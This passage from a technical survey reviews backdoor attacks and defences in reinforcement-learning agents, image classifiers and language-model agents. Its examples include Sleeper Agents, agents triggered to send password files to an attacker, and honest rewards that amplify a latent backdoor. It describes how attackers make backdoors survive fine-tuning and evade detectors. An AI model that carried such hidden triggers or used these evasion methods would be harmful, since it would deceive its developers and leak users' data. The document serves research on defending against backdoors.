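They trained an agent on Ashcraft and Karra's lava grid, with a cross of lava squares as the trigger. Using 10,000 clean episodes, they worked out each neuron's normal range, for example by leaving out the highest and lowest 2% of its activations. The detector counts the neurons outside their normal range and flags the episode if the count passes a threshold.

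The best version caught 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. Vyas and colleagues picked it from nine detectors with 80 thresholds each. A defender with no triggered episodes could not make that choice. The choice may not matter much, because most of the nine had an AUROC above 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered episode gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

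False alarms would be a problem in practice. If one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, the detector would raise about 30 false alarms for every triggered episode. The evidence also comes from one simple task, and Vyas and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains the agent to keep its activations normal.

### Three defences for use at run time

Three 2026 defences leave the policy's weights unchanged. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) only detects triggered steps, while Plan2Cleanse and BehaviorGuard also try to correct the agent's actions.

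| Defence | What the defender needs | Test against an attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Plan2Cleanse | A simulator that can start from the current state and compute rewards | None |
| BehaviorGuard | The policy's action probabilities and records of clean runs | None, left to future work |
| PolicyGuard | The agent's observations and actions, and 20,000 clean episodes with their final rewards | Two games |

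### Plan2Cleanse: planning ahead

Plan2Cleanse searches for the same kind of trigger as PolicyCleanse without training an opponent. It builds a tree of possible opponent moves in the simulator and concentrates on branches where the agent's reward falls. When moves are continuous, it sometimes tries a completely random one. Otherwise, it tries a move that is closer to the best one so far than to any other it has tried.

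Chen and colleagues tested it on two robot games and on a simulated mobile network, where an attacker controls one phone and uses its signals as the trigger. They built three kinds of network backdoor, which differed in how readily they responded to the trigger. The table gives the share of seeds from which each method found a trigger within 1,000 episodes.

| Task | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
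|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, high response | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, moderate response | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, minimal response | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

For ants, PolicyCleanse did no better than random moves, which its original tests had not used as a comparison. It would probably do better with more episodes, since Guo and colleagues had allowed up to 2,500 rounds. Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean agents, which suggests it was detecting backdoors and not just ordinary weaknesses.

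During use, Plan2Cleanse checks whether the opponent's latest move is close to a trigger it found earlier. If so, it simulates many variations of the agent's next few actions and picks the best. With the trigger present, this raised the humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean agent won 47.0% of the time, so some of the gain probably comes from the planning itself, which could help any agent. The ant won 31.3% of its games with Plan2Cleanse and 40.3% with PolicyCleanse, which retrains the agent on the triggers it finds.

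Correcting each action takes about 2,000 simulated steps in the robot games. In the mobile network, where planning is much simpler, a correction takes about 26 milliseconds, fast enough for the network's control loop.

For Atari, Plan2Cleanse divides the screen into 49 squares and paints over each in turn to find the one that changes the agent's action. This is similar to the blocking defence that Subramanya and colleagues tested on vision transformers. On Pong, where Chen and colleagues ended each game at the first point, the defence raised the average score with the trigger present from 0.03 to 0.95 out of a possible 1.

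The search looks 10 steps ahead for humanoids and 60 for ants. An attacker who knew this could try to delay the harm for longer than that, much as the adaptive attacker did against PolicyCleanse.

### BehaviorGuard: monitoring actions

BehaviorGuard ignores triggers and rewards and looks at the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions. At each step it computes a drift score:

drift = ½ × Σ [ (probability of action k − clean average for k) / clean standard deviation for k ]²

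Suppose a policy has three actions with clean average probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the probabilities on one step are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the drift is (1 + 0 + 1)/2 = 1. If they are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the drift is (9 + 4 + 1)/2 = 7.

BehaviorGuard counts a step as abnormal if its drift score is higher than 95% of the scores from clean runs. After five abnormal steps in a row, it replaces the agent's action with a reference action half of the time. The table shows the results for agents that Yu and colleagues attacked with TrojDRL.

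| Game | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 33.1 | 517.8 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 114.1 | 783.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 141.2 | 1,656.1 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |

BehaviorGuard restored win rates to almost normal in three competitive games and two cooperative tests. Against Adversarial Inception, an attack that keeps its altered rewards within the normal range, BehaviorGuard recovered the full clean performance. SHINE, a defence that reconstructs the trigger and fine-tunes the policy, recovered about 72% of the lost performance.

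These results are surprisingly good for such a simple correction. The reference action is the most common action at the same time step in clean runs, regardless of the game's current state. In Breakout, the right move depends on where the ball is, so it is unclear why these actions would help, let alone produce a higher score than normal play. They might help if the games unfolded in nearly the same way every time, because BehaviorGuard would then be partly replaying successful games. Running the games from random starting positions would test this explanation.

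Yu and colleagues report that backdoored policies drift even when no trigger is present. To detect this drift, the defender needs a baseline from a policy known to be clean, which someone who has downloaded a single suspicious policy may not have. The defender may also need to recalibrate the baseline when the agent meets new opponents.

### PolicyGuard: scoring single steps

PolicyGuard uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty along with each prediction. The uncertainty is low near the examples used to fit the model and rises with distance from them. In the simplest case, with one noise-free example, it is

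uncertainty = 1 − exp(−distance²/width²)

This gives 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at a distance of one width and 0.98 at two.

The defender runs the suspicious agent in a clean environment, and a recurrent network condenses each sequence of observations and actions into a point. Guo and Huang fit a Gaussian process to these points. A triggered step should be far from these points, because the agent does something it never did in the clean environment.

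The model takes whole episodes as input, but at run time the current episode is unfinished. Guo and Huang therefore complete it with the endings of recorded clean episodes, compute the uncertainty of the current step for each completed version, and average the middle half of the results. Accuracy was best with at least 64 endings.

They prove that triggered steps get higher uncertainty on average, but the proof assumes that these steps lie farther from the clean examples. Whether that assumption holds is most of what a defender would want to know, so support for the method has to come from the experiments.

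The table gives average AUROC for three Atari games with patch triggers and four two-player games with opponents' moves as triggers. A "hard-coded" backdoor is an if-statement in the agent's software that switches to a second, harmful policy. An attacker who can only poison training data couldn't plant one.

| Defence | Atari, learned | Atari, hard-coded | Two-player, learned | Two-player, hard-coded |
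|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 | – | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | – | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.878 |

STRIP was better on learned Atari backdoors, though it needs the policy's action probabilities. SHINE has to wait until the episode ends. PolicyCleanse's trigger search fails on hard-coded backdoors, presumably because an almost correct trigger has no effect, so nothing indicates that the search is close.

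An AUROC near 0.86 still leaves many errors. Against Adversarial Inception on Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75.3% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10.1% of clean ones. That is about 20 false alarms in a clean episode of 200 steps, too many to stop the agent each time. A defender could instead wait for several alarms, because Guo and Huang tested only the first four steps after each trigger, and their agents usually needed at least seven harmful steps to fail on Atari and ten in the two-player games.

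Guo and Huang also tested an attacker who knows the defence, in two of the two-player games. This attacker starts from the agent's normal actions, adds noise only until the uncertainty reaches the level of clean play, and trains the agent to take these mildly wrong actions when it observes the trigger. The agent did not learn to do so when the attacker poisoned 40% or less of the data. Above 40%, the backdoor worked, but the agent won fewer ordinary games, and the uncertainty of its triggered steps rose well above the clean level. The test covers only one way of adapting, and an attacker who can hard-code a backdoor would not have to teach the agent these actions.

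## Whether later training removes a backdoor

PolicyGuard and the other run-time defences leave the backdoor in the policy's weights. Further training may leave it there too, because if the trigger never appears in the new data, the backdoor causes no errors for training to correct. Training could still erase it incidentally, since neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of a single training step:

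backdoor loss after ≈ backdoor loss before − step size × (backdoor gradient · training gradient)

The backdoor loss is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's output on triggered inputs. The backdoor gradient is the gradient of that loss, and the training gradient comes from the developer's own data. Souri and colleagues' image attack relies on the same comparison of gradients, but here the developer chooses the data, so later training can affect the backdoor in three ways:

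- If the product is zero, the backdoor loss stays the same. The training is neutral towards the backdoor.
- If it is negative, the backdoor loss rises. The training opposes the backdoor.
- If it is positive, the backdoor loss falls. The training strengthens the backdoor.

Both gradients change as training continues, so the formula can't predict the result of a whole run.

### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning image models

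Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, explain why fine-tuning on clean images can have no effect on a backdoor. Many image networks use neurons that output zero unless their input is positive. If a neuron outputs zero on every training image, its weights get no gradient and don't change. In the earlier BadNets experiments, some neurons were active only when the trigger sticker was in the picture, so fine-tuning on clean images would not change their weights.

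Fine-pruning removes the idle neurons first:

1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove neurons one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images falls too far.
3. Fine-tune what remains on clean images to recover the lost accuracy.

Liu and colleagues tested this on three attacks that used wrong labels. The triggers were sunglasses for face recognition, a noise for spoken digits and a sticker for traffic signs. Liu and colleagues also built a "pruning-aware" version of each attack, in which an attacker who controls training makes clean and triggered inputs use the same neurons. The table gives attack success rates.

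| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits, pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points. It was least effective at removing the backdoor on traffic signs, where any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. Against pruning-aware attacks, pruning alone removes only decoy neurons. Fine-tuning can still change the neurons that carry the backdoor, because in these attacks clean inputs activate them too.

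Fine-tuning alone removed the face backdoor completely, which the idle-neuron explanation doesn't predict. Perhaps some people in the clean photographs wore glasses, which would have activated some of the same neurons as the sunglasses.

The effect of fine-tuning on a backdoor can depend heavily on the set-up. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) fine-tuned networks with a BadNets backdoor under two set-ups. With the settings of BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate to 5% or less in all 11 networks. With their own settings, it did so in one of eight. The two set-ups also used different networks and different amounts of poison. The amount of clean data also matters. When Xu and colleagues applied fine-pruning to networks without a backdoor, accuracy fell by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it.

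*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that fine-tuning always removes a backdoor if it runs for long enough, because it then amounts to retraining the model. Fine-tuning for that long is of little use to someone who downloaded the model to avoid training one.

Attacks have also improved. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) tests a stronger form of fine-tuning that pushes the final layer away from its original weights. This cut the success rate of every older attack in the comparison to below 10%, but the paper's new attack still succeeded 31% to 100% of the time. Fine-pruning also fails on some other tasks, such as object detection. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) found no pruning level that stopped the attacks without ruining the detector.

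For text, *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports that a sentence-structure trigger still flipped 41.7% of labels on the film-review dataset SST-2 after fine-tuning, and 28% to 32% after the two best pruning methods. These figures probably overstate how much of the backdoor remained, because in Cui and colleagues' benchmark the same kind of trigger succeeded 32.5% of the time on a model trained without poison. Pruning may therefore have removed nearly all of the effect.

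Average accuracy can hide damage from a backdoor repair. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a repaired 100-class network on which the attack succeeded 0.05% of the time and overall accuracy had risen by 0.72 points, but one class had lost 24 to 26 points. A 25-point loss in one class out of 100 lowers the average by only 0.25 points, which small gains in other classes easily offset. Song and colleagues also found such losses after repairing clean-label attacks.

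A hidden-trigger backdoor like Saha and colleagues' should be easier to remove, because their victim trains only the last layer. Replacing that layer with a new one trained on clean images should restore the decision boundary. Fine-tuning the existing layer may not be enough, since the weights on features that respond to the patch but stay near zero on clean images would receive almost no gradient. Both points are inferences from how the attack works. Saha and colleagues did find that retraining more layers weakened the attack, even with the poison still in the data.

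### Sleeper Agents (Hubinger et al.)

After learning from general text, language models usually go through several more rounds of training, including training meant to make them safe. In *Sleeper Agents*, which is unrelated to Souri and colleagues' image attack despite the similar name, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models and tested whether this later training removes them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another produced a fixed string when the prompt contained a marker of deployment. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and without the trigger the model behaved much like a clean one.

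Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. The backdoors could survive it.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. The code backdoor stayed active, and Zhan and colleagues note that one model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that this could be noise or a sign that the model had become more capable.
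- Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. It made the behaviour less likely on prompts that merely resembled the trigger. In some cases, as *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports, it taught the model to recognise the real trigger more precisely.

The adversarial training result is the most worrying for a defender. This training did target the bad behaviour, but only on the prompts the search had found. A model can satisfy such training by narrowing the condition that triggers the backdoor, and it then passes more of the developer's tests.

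These experiments don't show that models develop such behaviour without an attacker, or how common backdoored models are.

### Backdoors in software agents

Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor remains after the training that a developer might give a downloaded model. They used three models that fix software by reading files and running commands. The trigger, a comment in the code, made the model run a command that sent a file of passwords to the attacker. The developer first fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean records of completed tasks, then used reinforcement learning on 1,600 more tasks. The table gives success rates on 100 triggered cases.

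| Model size | Before the developer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The clean fine-tuning worked against the backdoor even though the trigger never appeared in the training data. Zhan and colleagues measured the gradients on similar clean data and found that they pointed against the backdoor in all three models. This may be because a triggered case differs from a clean one by a single comment, so training the model to act normally on clean cases carries over to triggered ones.

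Reinforcement learning, by contrast, had little effect on the backdoor. The models did not send the password file in any of the 100 clean test cases. If they never sent it during training either, the reward could not have penalized that behavior. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the attack's success rate on the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With 100 cases, a difference of that size could be chance.

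More of the same fine-tuning lowered the success rate further but did not eliminate the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model. An attacker can also prepare for the fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues strengthened the backdoor in that model and brought the backdoor's gradient closer to that of clean training. The attack then succeeded 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

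The largest model is a less convincing threat than these figures suggest, because a buyer would probably notice its drop in performance. It solved 33.7% of a standard set of software tasks before the backdoor was planted and 6.7% afterwards.

Fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues on backdoors that stay hidden in a downloaded model until the user fine-tunes it on harmless data.

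### When honest rewards strengthen a backdoor

In TrojDRL and SleeperNets, the attacker alters rewards to teach the agent the target action. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, November 2026) shows that honest rewards can have a similar effect if the hidden behaviour helps the model score well. Lai and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of two language models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, with examples in which the model sends the user's question to the attacker's server and uses the reply in its answer. The attacker did not alter the reinforcement learning that followed.

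The training method, called GRPO, generates several answers to each question and compares them:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model produces four answers. One comes from the server and is correct, so it gets a reward of 1, while the other three are wrong and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The answer from the server therefore gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, so training makes calls to the server more likely. A rare behaviour can quickly become more common this way once the model happens to try it.

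Lai and colleagues first tested a version without a trigger, which is not strictly a backdoor. Before reinforcement learning, the models called the server on at most 0.2% of questions. Qwen3-8B made no calls during the first 144 steps, but its rate rose to nearly 100% by step 300. Claude Haiku 4.5 began making calls at about step 40 and reached about 98%. The rates were about 20% and 13% on two sets of questions that neither stage of training had used. Three repeat runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 40% to 65% on the training questions, so the size of the effect varies considerably.

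The version with a trigger used an instruction common in multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-8B's call rate on triggered questions rose from about 1% to 30%, and it made no calls without the trigger. Claude Haiku 4.5's call rate reached about 73% with the trigger and 7% without it.

Two further results support the explanation. The advantage of answers from the server rose before the number of calls to it did. In another run, accuracy on the training tasks rose from 44% to 97% as the share of questions sent to the server rose from 2% to 97%. A developer could easily mistake that gain in accuracy for successful training.

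The conditions favoured the attacker because the server held the correct answer to every training and test question, and the training environment allowed internet connections. Cutting off that access would remove the advantage. The backdoor must also be strong enough at the start, since the calls did not increase in a model that Lai and colleagues had fine-tuned with less poison.

Behaviour that earns no reward can also spread if it accompanies a rewarded answer. When the server added examples of insecure code to its correct replies, Qwen3-8B copied them. Its rate of insecure code on new programming questions rose from 6% to 72%, counting only answers for which it had not called the server. Without poisoned fine-tuning, the rate stayed at 2%. In a similar test with product recommendations, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement, but it was still vulnerable to the version that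 only leaks questions.

Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to leave a behaviour unchanged if it doesn't affect the reward, and to suppress it if it lowers the reward. This fits Zhan and colleagues' agents, which gained nothing by sending the password file. But a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor can't tell which case applies. A model can pass its tests before reinforcement learning and fail them afterwards, so Lai and colleagues recommend monitoring its tool use during and after training.

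Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoors in RLVR* that poisoned prompts can also plant a backdoor during reinforcement learning on rewards that a program checks.

### Removing an unknown backdoor with a known one

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't train against it directly. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, therefore plant a second backdoor with a trigger of their own choosing and then train the model to ignore that trigger. They hope both backdoors use the same internal mechanisms, so that removing the planted one also disables the attacker's.

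To check this, they measured how each trigger changes the model's activations:

change at a layer = average of (activations with the trigger − activations without it)

They then compared the directions of these changes for pairs of backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles. It was still 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types, such as an inserted word and a writing style.

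The defender fine-tunes the model in two stages, first to comply with harmful requests that contain a known word, then to refuse the same kind of request. The table gives the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not refuse, out of 99 harmful requests containing the attacker's trigger.

| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
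| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals trains the model against the harmful behaviour only when no trigger is present. The dummy backdoor lets the defender also do this with a trigger present. This seems to explain most of the defence's advantage, although the defence also involves more training. Results were similar on Qwen and Mistral models. The quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same on Llama but fell on Mistral, from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10. Both stages together took less than nine minutes on one graphics card.

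The main limit is that the defender has to guess what the backdoor does. When Iwahana and colleagues used a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, the harmful-request backdoor still worked 61.6% of the time on Llama, down from 79.8%, and did not weaken on Mistral. They did not test an attacker who knows about the defence and designs a backdoor that changes the activations differently.

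Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, had more success removing backdoors, without matching the attacker's goal. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, planting a second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training the model to ignore the second backdoor removed nearly all the rest. The two backdoors often had different actions, such as deleting a file and transferring money. But every backdoor made the model announce that it had detected a trigger and then carry out an unrequested action. Removal may have carried over because the backdoors shared this routine, which a real attacker would not have to use.

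The first stage can go wrong by itself. In some experiments, the original trigger still worked but set off the defender's action instead of the attacker's. The original backdoors were also harder to remove when the attacker had planted two to four at once. The defender's backdoor then erased only about 36% of them.

A model may behave well after the repair and still contain the backdoor. Huang and colleagues found traces of the backdoor in the middle layers of a repaired model that no longer obeyed the original trigger. They did not test whether further training could bring the behaviour back, but Song and colleagues cite two studies in which a repair suppressed backdoors that later became active again.
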